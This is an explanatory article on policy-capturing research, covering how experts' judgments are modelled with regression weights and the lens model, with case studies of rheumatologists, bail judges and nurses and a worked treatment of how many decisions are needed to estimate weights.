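# Learning an expert's tradeoffs from few decisions: what policy-capturing research shows

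## How a person's judgments are turned into a set of weights

Policy capturing is a method for working out how a person weighs information when making judgments. A researcher shows the person a series of cases described by the same few kinds of facts, records the person's judgments, and fits a statistical model that reproduces those judgments from the facts. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s to study clinicians, judges, admissions committees and managers. They call each fact a cue. A cue's weight is how much the judgment changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. A person's policy is the rule, usually a set of weights, that turns the cues into a judgment.

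*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes two rheumatologists in the same department who shared the care of the same patients but differed systematically over how severe some patients' arthritis was. To find out why, researchers had both doctors rate 50 "paper patients", written case summaries with five cues: a score for the state of the joints, functional capacity, pain, morning stiffness, and the patient's own overall assessment. The doctors believed they worked in much the same way, but the models of their ratings were quite different. The patient's own assessment had a large weight in one doctor's model and none in the other's.

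The arithmetic is ordinary multiple regression. Picture a table with one row per patient, five columns for the cues and a sixth for the doctor's rating. The model is

Ys = b0 + b1X1 + b2X2 + b3X3 + b4X4 + b5X5 + e

where Ys is the rating, the X's are the cues, the b's are the weights (b0 is a constant), and e is whatever the weighted sum leaves over. The researcher takes the weights that make the sum of the squared leftovers, across all 50 patients, as small as possible. This works because the cues vary separately. Some patients have severe pain and little stiffness, others the reverse, and from the way the ratings follow one or the other it is possible to tell which matters more to the doctor.

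The regression also gives R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the cues explain, which measures how well the model fits. Kirwan and colleagues cite a study of 89 rheumatologists in which the models accounted for 73 per cent of the variance.

### Raw and standardized weights

The b's in the equation are raw weights, in points of rating per unit of the cue. Suppose a doctor's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rise by 0.2 points for each minute of morning stiffness and by 4 points for each step on a pain scale. If we record stiffness in hours instead, its weight becomes 12, though the doctor's judgments haven't changed. So we can't judge how important a cue is from the size of its raw weight. But we can use raw weights to work out tradeoffs between cues. For this doctor, one step of pain counts as much as 20 minutes of stiffness.

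To compare cues measured in different units, researchers usually use standardized weights, or betas. A beta is the raw weight times the standard deviation of the cue, divided by the standard deviation of the judgments. If stiffness has a raw weight of 0.2 points per minute and a standard deviation of 30 minutes across the cases, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, its beta is 0.2 × 30 / 20 = 0.30. The beta would be the same if stiffness were measured in hours, but it depends on which patients the researcher picked. In a set of cases where stiffness has a standard deviation of only 10 minutes, and that of the ratings is still about 20 points, the beta drops to 0.10 even though the doctor's raw weight hasn't changed.

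Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compared the main theories of judgment and found that they all treat weight as a tradeoff but disagree about how to measure it. Researchers in Brunswik's tradition, for instance, rescale the betas to sum to 1, so one cue can gain weight only if another loses it. Shanteau warns that nobody can interpret a weight without knowing the scale of its cue.

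Regression weights can also mislead when cues are correlated. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, used a textbook case in which the judgments correlate 0.40 with one cue and 0 with a second, while the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. The regression gives betas of 0.80 and −0.57, so the second cue gets a large negative weight even though it is uncorrelated with the judgments. The betas would be the same if the judge had never seen that cue. Hoffman proposed using a "relative weight" instead, which is each beta multiplied by the cue's correlation with the judgments and divided by R². In this case, the relative weights are 1 and 0.

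Relative weights are tidier, but they can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding a cue the judge uses. A judge who marks cases down for the second cue, in just that proportion, produces the same correlations, yet the cue's relative weight is zero. A tradeoff concerns how the judgment changes when one cue changes and the others stay fixed, so the regression weight is the right measure, provided that the model contains the cues the judge used. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two measures rank them in the same order and this problem does not arise.

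### Paramorphic models

Even if the equation fits the doctor's judgments well, it doesn't show that the doctor mentally multiplies pain by four and stiffness by 0.2, then adds the results. Hoffman's paper is mostly remembered for explaining why. If a judge's judgments match the formula X + Y, they match the square root of X² + 2XY + Y² just as well, because the two formulas always give the same number for positive sums. One formula looks like simple addition and the other like a complicated interaction between the cues, but no quantity of judgments could show which one the judge uses.

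Hoffman used the term "paramorphic representation" for a formula that reproduces a person's judgments but leaves open the process behind them. He borrowed the word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. The chemical formula is correct for both minerals but doesn't specify their crystal structure.

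In one of Hoffman's examples, a counselling psychologist judged people's sociability from eight personality scores, and explained in a long interview that some scores mattered only in pairs and most mattered only when they were extreme. Hoffman built a model with those features, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments after a correction for overfitting. A plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. These correlations don't establish whether the psychologist was mistaken about the method or the weighted sum was just a very good approximation to a more complicated one.

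Kenneth Hammond, the psychologist who did most to establish the method, was less careful. He and his colleagues wrote in 1964 that clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure both in function and in content". Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that he later withdrew this claim and listed the overemphasis on regression among his own mistakes. Kirwan and colleagues keep to Hoffman's position. They describe their models as descriptive "in a mathematical rather than a psychological sense", though they allow that a model might also turn out to be psychologically correct.

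### The lens model and its equation

The analysis so far doesn't use the actual severity of anyone's arthritis, so it can describe an expert's policy clearly even when the policy is wrong. To find out how good the judgments are, a researcher has to compare them with the criterion, which is the true state or later outcome the expert is trying to judge. The comparison also has to show where the errors come from. The method for doing this came from research on vision.

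Egon Brunswik wanted to know how people perceive things correctly when the evidence of their senses is so unreliable. A viewer can't directly access the size of a distant object, and has to judge it from the image on the retina and various fallible cues to distance. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) treated perception as an achievement that gives a person a steadier grasp of the surroundings despite such unreliable evidence. His diagram puts the object on one side, the judgment on the other, and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the object to the cues and meet again at the judgment, like light through a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, point out that his colleague Fritz Heider had drawn the lens first, but had no interest in measuring it.

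In 1955 Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied Brunswik's lens model of vision to clinical judgment. Ten clinicians had judged the intelligence of 78 patients from a Rorschach inkblot test, with a standard IQ test as the criterion. Hammond used the same four Rorschach cues to fit one regression to the IQ scores and a separate one to each clinician's judgments. When he fitted the clinicians' models on 39 of the patients and tested them on the other 39, the median correlation between the predictions and the clinicians' judgments was 0.85.

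In 1964 Hammond, with Carolyn Hursch and other colleagues, turned the diagram into an equation, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year into the form that researchers still use:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the terms "cue" and "criterion" with physicians who use biopsy slides to estimate how long patients with Hodgkin's disease will live. The cues are features of the slide, and the criterion is the number of months the patient survived.

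- ra is achievement, the correlation between the physician's estimates and actual survival.
- Re is predictability, the multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion: how closely a weighted sum of slide features can track survival at all.
- Rs is consistency, the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments: how closely a weighted sum can track the physician.
- G is matching, the correlation between the scores from the two linear models. It is high if the features that count in the estimates are also the ones that count for survival, in similar proportions.
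- C is the unmodelled component, the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. If it is positive, the physician knows something valid that the model of the judgments misses, either because a cue is absent from it or because a weighted sum cannot express how the physician uses one.

The equation holds for any set of data, whatever the expert is thinking, because it follows from the algebra of least squares. In standard units, the criterion and the judgments each equal their model's prediction plus a leftover. Least squares guarantees that the leftovers are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both predictions. When the two sums are multiplied out to get their correlation, the terms that pair a prediction with a leftover are therefore zero. The remaining terms are G times the predictions' standard deviations, Re and Rs, and C times the leftovers' standard deviations,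 which are the two square roots.

For an expert with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.1, the first part is 0.50 and the second is 0.04, so achievement is about 0.55. If the fitted model makes the judgments instead, it applies the policy with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1, the second part disappears, and accuracy is G·Re = 0.63. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use this product to estimate how accurate judgments would be if a model of the expert replaced the expert. Across the 259 tasks they pooled, the product averaged 0.64, while the people's achievement averaged 0.55. Researchers call this practice judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique also called bootstrapping.

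From the start, the equation helped show where judgments went wrong. An earlier study had asked clinicians with three levels of training to predict 30 patients' IQ scores from ten Rorschach cues, and had concluded that experience made no difference. Hammond and colleagues reanalysed it in 1964 and found that the better trained clinicians had higher matching, meaning that their weights were closer to the ones that predicted IQ. The groups were alike in consistency and in the unmodelled component. Predictability was about 0.65 after the usual correction for overfitting, which was considerable with ten cues and only 30 patients. The uncorrected figure of 0.79 would leave plenty of room for improvement.

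Dhami and Mumpower describe Re as a ceiling on achievement, which is true only when C is zero. In Hammond's 1955 data, the four cues had a multiple correlation (Re) of 0.48 with IQ, and the clinicians' median achievement was 0.47. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64. An expert's achievement can exceed Re when the expert has information beyond the cues in the model.

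A low Rs could equally well mean that the expert is inconsistent or that the expert steadily follows a policy that is not a weighted sum. Its name suggests inconsistency, and *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) treats the shortfall as a measure of it. Having the expert judge the same cases again can separate the two explanations. Hoffman had two people judge the intelligence of 100 others from written profiles, twice, several days apart. For one judge, the weighted sum explained all the stable variance in the judgments. For the other, about 18 per cent of the variance was still unexplained after allowing for inconsistency.

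The equation also doesn't measure whether a person's judgments are too high or too low on average. Correlations ignore averages, so a doctor who rates every patient 20 points too high has the same achievement as one who gets the level right. Doherty and colleagues mention that Stewart and Lusk extended the equation to cover this error.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People fit models to an expert's judgments to predict the expert's next decision, to recover the weights the expert uses, or to predict the criterion. The criterion is what turns out to be true of the patient or applicant, whatever the expert would have said. A model can do well at one of these three tasks and badly at another.

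Suppose an admissions officer judges applicants on two cues, a test score and school grades, which correlate 0.9 among the applicants. In standard units, the officer gives the test a weight of 0.8 and grades a weight of 0.2. A model fitted to a handful of decisions reverses these weights, so it badly misrepresents the officer's priorities. Yet its scores correlate 0.96 with the scores that the officer's real policy would give (this correlation is the model's fidelity), because an applicant who is strong on one cue is nearly always strong on the other. The model will predict the officer's decisions very well as long as the cues remain this closely correlated. It fails on the rare applicant with a very high test score and very low grades. For someone two standard deviations above average on the test and two below on grades, the officer's policy gives a score of +1.2 and the model gives −1.2.

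Suppose also that success at university correlates 0.3 with the test and 0.4 with grades. The officer's policy, applied without error, then correlates 0.33 with success. The mistaken model correlates 0.39, so its errors about the officer's weights make it a better predictor of how students do.

The weights can also be estimated accurately when individual decisions are hard to predict, because an erratic officer's lapses average out over hundreds of decisions. The number of decisions needed therefore depends on what the model is for. In the admissions example, a few dozen ordinary applicants might be enough to predict most of the officer's choices, but telling a weight of 0.8 from one of 0.2 depends on the few applicants whose test scores and grades disagree.

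### When there is no outcome to fit

If the aim is to predict the criterion, the most direct approach is to fit the regression to recorded outcomes instead of an expert's judgments. The cues and the arithmetic can stay the same. Policy capturing is still possible when no outcomes have been recorded, because it needs only an expert who is willing to judge the cases, but the resulting model reproduces the expert's mistakes along with the expert's knowledge.

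The name "policy capturing" comes from researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas. In the 1950s they realised that linear programming could find the best assignment of recruits to jobs, given the value to the Air Force of each person in each job. Everyone told them that nobody knew those values. Joe Ward, one of the researchers, recalled in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* that they replied that the Air Force could then dismiss its job counselors and assign people at random. Since the counselors were presumably doing some good, the group fitted regressions to the counselors' judgments and used the predictions in place of the missing values. Without the real values, however, nobody could check how good the counselors were.

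The terms "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis" both came from that group in the early 1960s, and researchers long used them as synonyms. By 1998, Thomas Stewart and Ray Cooksey, author of the standard textbook, were distinguishing the two. Policy capturing in the narrow sense is regression on one person's judgments, usually of hypothetical cases. Judgment analysis is the fuller Brunswikian study, which also includes the criterion side of the lens and uses cases that resemble the expert's real ones. Researchers have not consistently followed this distinction, and the design without the criterion side remains the most common.

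Researchers can have good reasons for leaving the criterion out. Dhami and Mumpower, following Cooksey, list several: the outcome may not be known until after the study ends, the law or research ethics may prevent access to it, or the cases may be invented. Sometimes the expert's decision makes the outcome impossible to observe. If a judge holds a defendant in custody, for example, nobody can learn whether that defendant would have come back for trial.

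Some judgments, such as how much a professor should earn, have no correct answer to check them against. Doherty and colleagues stress that a policy contains a person's goals and values as well as beliefs about the facts, and that two policies may differ because of "honest differences of opinion". Their example is a study that Roose and Doherty carried out at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, after a complaint that the university paid women less than men. The researchers had 42 faculty members assign salaries to profiles that listed 28 facts about a person's education and performance but left out gender. They captured each judge's policy, applied all 42 policies to the records of 349 real colleagues, and compared the average salary the policies gave each colleague with that person's actual salary. The comparison showed a modest bias by sex, and the university adjusted some salaries.

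## Choosing the cases and the information the expert sees

The cases an expert judges in a policy-capturing study can come from the expert's own work, such as patient files or court hearings, or the researcher can invent them. With invented cases the researcher controls every cue, usually through a factorial design, which combines each level of one cue with each level of the others so that the cues are uncorrelated across the whole set. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies. Researchers had constructed the cases in 98 of them, and 76 of those 98 used a factorial design.

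### Why correlated cues blur the weights

The admissions officer in the earlier example gives test scores a weight of 0.8 and grades 0.2, and the two cues correlate 0.9 among real applicants. Suppose, for simplicity, that every applicant is either high (+1) or low (−1) on each cue. A correlation of 0.9 then means that 95 applicants in 100 are high on both cues or low on both, and the other 5 are high on one and low on the other.

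An applicant who is high on both gets a score of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8, would give the same score. The researcher can therefore determine the sum of the two weights from the 95 matching applicants, but needs the 5 mixed applicants to estimate each weight separately.

If the random variation in the officer's ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each weight is about 0.11 with these 100 applicants. With uncorrelated cues, 50 of the 100 would be mixed and the standard error would be 0.05. The researcher would need more than 500 of the correlated applicants to match that precision. Because the sum of the two weights is nearly fixed, an estimate that is too high for one cue is usually too low for the other.

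When two cues have correlation r, a set of cases is as informative about each cue's weight as 1 − r² times as many cases with uncorrelated cues. A hundred cases are therefore equivalent to 19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 75 at 0.5, so moderate correlations do little harm. With more than two cues, r² is replaced by the share of a cue's variance that all the other cues together can predict, and statisticians call the remaining share the cue's tolerance. Tolerance can be low even when no two cues are highly correlated. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, described 20 real patients by five cues, and no two cues correlated above 0.62. Yet the patients' level of consciousness had a tolerance of only 0.18, and the researchers had to drop it from their models.

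Cases with uncorrelated cues are useful only if the expert weighs the cues as they would in ordinary cases. Lane, Murphy and Marques (1982), in *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, tested this by capturing the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation among the cues. The raw weights did not change significantly across patterns, but the standardized weights and the correlations between cues and judgments did.

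Much of this follows algebraically if a person's policy stays fixed. If the admissions officer always applies raw weights of 0.8 to the test and 0.2 to grades, without error, then raising the correlation between the two cues from 0 to 0.9 raises the correlation between grades and the ratings from 0.24 to 0.94. It also lowers the standardized weight of the test from 0.97 to 0.81. The algebra can't show whether real people keep their policies fixed, and 14 people are too few to rule out modest shifts.

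An experiment by Moore and Holbrook, described by Dhami and colleagues, provides some evidence of such shifts. The 62 students in it rated how likely they were to buy various cars, first with uncorrelated cues and a month later with more plausible combinations. The weights of two of the five cues differed between the sets, but the models fitted to the two sets predicted the students' ratings of a further 17 cars equally well.

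### Brunswik's case for real cases

Brunswik thought factorial designs destroy what psychologists want to study. People learn from experience which cues go together, and they use one cue in place of another that is missing or unreliable. A factorial set removes those regularities, and some of its combinations may be impossible. He also accused psychologists of a double standard, because they sampled people carefully in order to generalize to other people but generalized to other situations from whatever they had set up in the laboratory.

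His alternative was representative design, in which the researcher samples cases from the situations that the conclusions are meant to cover. In a study published in 1944 of how well people judge size, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks. At random moments he asked her to stop and estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and he collected 180 estimates.

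Few researchers can work like that, and Hammond proposed a compromise in which researchers may construct cases if these have the same ranges, distributions and correlations as real ones. When he and his colleagues captured the policies of 21 highway engineers, they described 40 actual highways by ten cues, taking eight from official records and measuring two from videotapes. They then presented the same information as film, bar graphs or formulas.

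Even Brunswik's followers have rarely done this. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in his tradition that used constructed cases, and only three kept the cues' natural pattern. None of the 33 that used a factorial design removed the unrealistic combinations, although that takes little effort and Brunswik had done it himself in the 1930s with drawings of faces. As in the admissions example, a common reason for preferring uncorrelated cues was that they make regression weights easier to estimate.

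### Bail on paper and in court

The best-known warning about constructed cases comes from a study of judges in San Diego. In *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) first asked 18 judges to set bail in eight invented robbery cases each. Four cues varied: the bail the prosecutor asked for, the bail the defence asked for, whether the accused had a criminal record, and how strong the accused's local ties were. Someone with strong ties had lived in San Diego for years and had a job and family there. Someone with weak ties had arrived a month or two earlier, was unemployed and had family elsewhere. Together, the judges saw each of the 36 combinations four times.

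Local ties had the clearest effect. Bail averaged about $2,800 for defendants with weak ties and $1,700 for those with strong ones. The prosecutor's request came next, and raising it from about $1,600 to about $6,250 added roughly $1,000. A criminal record had a smaller effect, and the defence's request had no detectable effect. This is a sensible policy if bail is meant to make people turn up for trial.

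Observers then recorded 106 cases in real hearings held by five of the same judges. In these hearings, bail depended almost entirely on the prosecutor's request. Leaving aside four murder cases, a regression on five cues explained 94 per cent of the variance in bail. The defence's request and the severity of the crime improved the prediction a little, while criminal record and local ties added nothing once the other cues were in the model.

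Local ties had some influence through the prosecutors, but in the wrong direction. In four of five crime categories, prosecutors asked for more bail from defendants with strong or moderate ties than from those with weak ones, though some of these comparisons rest on only two or three people. By following the prosecutors, the judges did roughly the opposite of what they had done with the written cases.

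Ebbesen and Konecni suspected that judges who knew a student was surveying them wanted to look impartial. Some judges also said that certain combinations of facts would never come up in a real hearing. In court, a high request usually meant a serious crime, so a busy judge could treat it as a summary of the file. In the constructed cases, every crime was a robbery and the request was unrelated to the other facts, so it may have been reasonable for a judge to rely on it less.

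In the court data, prosecutors who appear before the same judges every week may ask for what they expect to get, in which case a regression exaggerates how far the judges follow them. Both studies also pooled the judges, so neither captured any one judge's policy. Still, Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, found the same pattern in two other courts, where judges relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench.

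Other comparisons of constructed and realistic cases have had mixed results. Dhami and colleagues list nine, of which six reported some difference in the captured policies and three did not. One of those three was a study of 19 labour arbitrators. Their decisions in 32 invented police disputes were compatible with those in 208 real disputes over teachers' pay, in that the most important cues ranked in the same order.

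Some of the differences may come from the statistics. Seven livestock judges appeared to use nine to eleven cues when they rated 64 pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated eight photographs of pigs. A regression on eight cases cannot yield eleven significant cues. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, warns against counting significant cues because the count depends on how many cues and cases the researcher presents.

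### The same patients on paper and in a simulator

In the bail studies, both the cases and the setting differed. Yang and colleagues kept the cases the same and changed only how they presented them. They asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students whether patients were at risk of sudden deterioration. The twenty patients came from records of real emergency admissions, and ten of them had later died, needed resuscitation or gone into intensive care. Five of the twenty appeared twice, which made 25 cases.

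The nurses first judged the cases from a booklet that listed blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Five to seven days later they judged the same cases in a mock hospital ward, with a computerized mannequin as the patient. They read the first four cues from a bedside monitor, heard the mannequin breathe, and worked out the level of consciousness from its speech or moans.

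| | Paper | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (correlation with what happened to the patient) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Matching (G) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between first and second judgments of repeated cases | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Average relative weight of breathing rate | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Nurses who gave breathing rate the most weight | 62 of 97 | 60 of 97 |

The nurses were less accurate with the mannequin than with the paper cases, and the statistical evidence for this difference is strong. Yang and colleagues attribute it to poorer matching, meaning that the nurses' weights were further from the ones that predict deterioration. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the drop in matching is borderline significant and the models behind it are fragile. With 25 yes-or-no answers and four cues, the regression reproduced more than half of the nurses' answers almost perfectly, which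 often happens with so few cases. All the nurses also did the paper version first, so the order could have contributed to the difference.

Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, analysed the same judgments but measured each cue's weight by its correlation with the judgments, rescaled so that the five weights add up to 1. The policies again looked similar in the two settings. The median weight of breathing rate was 0.275 on paper and 0.280 in the simulator. Experienced nurses gave breathing rate less weight than students did on paper, but they gave it more weight in the simulator, where the difference between the groups was no longer significant. In a model of all the nurses together, heart rate was the best single predictor on paper and breathing rate was the best in the simulator.

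On this measure, breathing rate has about half the weight that the regressions gave it, for the same nurses and patients. Part of the gap exists because one analysis used four cues and the other five, but correlations also spread weight among cues that vary together. Yang and Thompson conclude that nurses relied too much on temperature, which had a weight of about 0.15 in their judgments and 0.05 in the model of actual outcomes. Yet in the paper cases, temperature added nothing to the prediction of the nurses' judgments once heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness were in the model. The nurses may have paid little attention to temperature and reacted instead to other signs that accompany it.

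So the simulator changed the nurses' accuracy more clearly than their policies. Yang and colleagues review earlier comparisons of written cases with real practice, which had mixed results. Nine rheumatologists rated real patients much as they rated written versions of the same patients some weeks later. But general practitioners' answers to written cases were not significantly related to how often they referred real patients to specialists.

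### Cues the researcher leaves out

The model can only include cues that the researcher recorded. If a missing cue is correlated with a recorded one, the recorded cue's estimated weight also includes the missing cue's weight times the slope that predicts the missing cue from the recorded one. Suppose the admissions officer gives grades a weight of 0.2 and test scores a weight of 0.8, and the slope that predicts test scores from grades is 0.9. If the researcher has the officer's decisions and the applicants' grades but not their test scores, grades will appear to have a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

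This could easily have happened with the bail hearings. Each of the five cues, including criminal record and local ties, predicted the judges' decisions when considered alone. An observer who had not written down the prosecutors' requests would have concluded that the judges were weighing the facts of the case for themselves.

In a factorial set, a missing cue that is uncorrelated with the others only adds to the scatter. But experts may fill the gap from what they know. A judge who reads that a defendant is unemployed and came to town last month might assume a criminal record if the page doesn't mention one, and the weight of local ties will then include some of the weight of a record. Stating such facts and keeping them constant helps prevent this. Ebbesen and Konecni described every defendant as an unmarried white man in his early twenties who had stolen goods worth about $900, so the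 captured policy applies only to defendants like that.

The researcher has to find out beforehand which facts the expert actually uses, by watching the expert work, reading old files and asking. Listing every conceivable fact doesn't work, because each extra cue requires more cases and people skim a crowded page. Cues should appear in the form the expert normally sees, such as an age in years instead of "young" or "old".

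### Ranges and repeats

Researchers can't detect the influence of a cue that barely varies. In the invented bail cases the defence never asked for more than $1,200, and its request made no detectable difference. In court the requests went up to $25,000 and did affect the outcome. When Ebbesen and Konecni selected 63 hearings with the same levels as the invented cases, the effect was again too small to be significant. They concluded that judges ignore low requests from the defence and pay attention to high ones.

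A wide range also makes the weights more precise. If the policy is a straight line over the whole range, doubling the spread of a cue improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of cases. But too wide a range can mix two policies. The regression explained 94 per cent of the variance in bail without the four murder cases, in which prosecutors asked for around $100,000, but only 80 per cent with them. The range should therefore match what the expert regularly meets.

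Some cases should appear twice so that the researcher can measure the expert's inconsistency, as Hoffman did with his two judges. Inconsistency is easy to underestimate. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight conjoint studies, surveys in which people choose between constructed profiles, and found that such designs often produce substantial measurement error, which biases the results. For example, if an expert answering yes or no accidentally gives the wrong answer in one case out of ten, a cue that really changes the share of yes answers by 50 percentage points will appear to change it by 40.

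### One expert, five cues, one hour

Suppose the expert is a judge who sets bail, and the cues are the five from the courtroom study. Yang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Cooksey's textbook of 5 to 10 cases per cue, which means 25 to 50 cases here, not counting repeats. They add that correlated cues and yes-or-no answers require more cases. If the judge needs a minute for each case, a one-hour session can include 40 different cases and 10 repeats, with five minutes free at the start and five at the end.

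The researcher does most of the work before the hour starts. He or she goes through a few hundred old files, leaves out murders, notes the range of each cue and how the cues correlate, and draws 30 cases at random. The researcher then adds 10 cases in which cues that normally agree disagree, such as a serious charge with a low request from the prosecutor. If two cues are as closely correlated as the test scores and grades above, they will disagree in only one or two of the 30 random cases. The 10 extra cases lower the correlation from 0.9 to about 0.4 and raise the usable information about the separate weights from 19 per cent to over 80. With five cues, the extra cases have to lower the correlation in several such pairs, so the researcher should check the tolerance of every cue before settling on the set. If the files hold too few unusual cases, the researcher can alter real ones and ask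 another judge to remove any that couldn't happen.

Picking cases by their cues in this way does not bias the raw weights, as long as a weighted sum describes the policy. But it changes the standardized weights and the model's fit, so to describe the judge's ordinary work, the researcher should standardize using the spread of the cues in the files. A computer could also choose each case based on the earlier answers, but a fixed set is easier to prepare and check.

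In the first five minutes, the judge tries a few practice cases and learns to answer in dollars, as in court. The 50 cases follow in random order, except that each repeat comes at least 20 cases after the original, with the name and other irrelevant details changed. A trial run with a colleague will show whether a minute per case is realistic. If each case takes two minutes, there is time for only 20 different cases and 5 repeats, and it would be better to drop a cue than to estimate five weights from so few cases.

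In the last five minutes of the hour, the researcher asks the judge which facts were missing and what the judge assumed about them. The files also record the bail this judge set in past hearings, so the researcher can then check whether a model fitted to the judge's answers predicts those amounts. A model fitted this way would have failed to predict bail in San Diego.

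## How many decisions it takes to estimate the weights

The judge in the last example gets through 40 different cases in an hour. Whether 40 is enough to recover the judge's weights depends on how far each estimated weight is likely to be from the true one. Statisticians measure this with the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the miss. For a standardized weight it is

SE = √( (1 − Rs²) / ((n − k − 1)(1 − Rj²)) )

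where n is the number of decisions, k is the number of cues, Rs is the expert's consistency, and Rj² is the share of cue j's variance that the other cues predict. Beckstead uses the same formula for raw weights, multiplied by the standard deviation of the judgments and divided by that of the cue.

The term 1 − Rs² is the share of the variance in the judgments that the model doesn't explain. The term n − k − 1 is the number of decisions minus one for each weight and one for the constant. A regression on five cues can fit six decisions perfectly, so the researcher needs at least seven to estimate the unexplained variance. The last term, 1 − Rj², is the cue's tolerance.

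### Five cues at 20, 50 and 100 decisions

Suppose the expert uses five uncorrelated cues with a consistency of 0.80, so that 1 − Rs² is 0.36. With 20 decisions, the standard error is √(0.36 / 14), or 0.16. The 95% margin is a little over two standard errors. The table also gives figures for a cue that shares half its variance with the others (Rj² = 0.5).

| Decisions | SE, uncorrelated cues | 95% margin | SE, Rj² = 0.5 | 95% margin |
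|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | ±0.34 | 0.23 | ±0.49 |
| 50 | 0.09 | ±0.18 | 0.13 | ±0.26 |
| 100 | 0.06 | ±0.12 | 0.09 | ±0.17 |

If an estimated weight is 0.30 after 20 decisions, the true weight could plausibly be anything from −0.04 to 0.64, so the researcher can't be sure whether the cue affects the expert's judgment, or in which direction. The range narrows to 0.12 to 0.48 after 50 decisions and 0.18 to 0.42 after 100. If the cue shares half its variance with the other cues, the range after 50 decisions is 0.04 to 0.56, so the researcher can tell that the weight is positive but has only a rough idea of its size.

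Halving the margin takes about four times as many decisions. A margin of ±0.10 takes about 147 decisions with uncorrelated cues and 285 when Rj² is 0.5. A more consistent expert needs to make fewer decisions. The precision that takes 50 decisions when Rs is 0.80 would take 29 if Rs were 0.90 and 84 if it were 0.60.

Rs in the formula is the model's fit to the decisions used to estimate it, which overstates the expert's long-run consistency when there are few decisions. With 20 decisions and five cues, a fit of 0.80 implies a long-run consistency of about 0.72. If the expert's long-run consistency were 0.80, the standard error at 20 decisions would be about 0.14 instead of 0.16.

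A tradeoff involves two weights, and the estimates of both contain error. When the cues are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between two weights is 1.4 times that of either one. After 50 decisions, the margin on the difference is ±0.26, so a researcher can't reliably tell a weight of 0.40 from one of 0.20. After 100 decisions, the margin is ±0.17, which is just small enough to tell them apart. For the judge with 40 cases, the margin on a single weight is ±0.21 at best. That would usually be precise enough to identify the cue that matters most, but not to rank the middling ones.

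These figures apply to ordinary regression on one expert's judgments. Researchers can reduce the errors by pulling the estimates towards a sensible prior guess. A model may need fewer decisions to match the expert's accuracy than to estimate the weights accurately, because it can match the expert without getting every weight right.

### Why a non-significant weight doesn't show an ignored cue

Researchers often count a cue as used if its weight is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% margin excludes zero. Beckstead accepts that an expert probably uses a cue with a significant weight, but objects to concluding that the expert ignores a cue whose weight is not significant. A weight can miss significance because the expert judged too few cases.

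He illustrates this with an example from Cooksey's textbook, in which one person judged 30 cases, each described by six cues. One cue had a standardized weight of 0.295. Its raw weight was 0.267 with a standard error of 0.146, and the ratio of the two, 1.83, fell short of the 2.07 needed for significance. A researcher following the usual practice would report that this person ignored the cue.

Beckstead then calculated the test's power, the chance of a significant result if the true weight is as large as the estimate. It was 42 per cent, so a study of this size would miss such a weight more often than not. With 40 cases of the same kind, the standard error would fall to 0.122 and the same weight would be significant. Another cue in the example had a raw weight of −0.423 and a standard error of 0.386. Beckstead calculated that the power for this cue was only 18 per cent, and that its weight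 would have needed about 85 cases to be significant.

Some statisticians object to calculating power after a study is done, and Beckstead acknowledges the criticism. The calculation uses the same ratio as the significance test, so it adds no new evidence. A weight that only just reaches significance always has a calculated power of about 50 per cent. The projections for larger studies also assume that the estimate would stay the same as cases were added, but it would change.

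The margin of error supports the same warning without the power calculation. For the first cue, the margin runs from about −0.04 to 0.63 in standardized units, which includes both zero and weights large enough to dominate the policy. To conclude that an expert ignores a cue, a researcher needs an estimate near zero with a narrow margin. With five uncorrelated cues and a consistency of 0.80, showing that a weight is no larger than about 0.10 in either direction would take the 147 decisions calculated above, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

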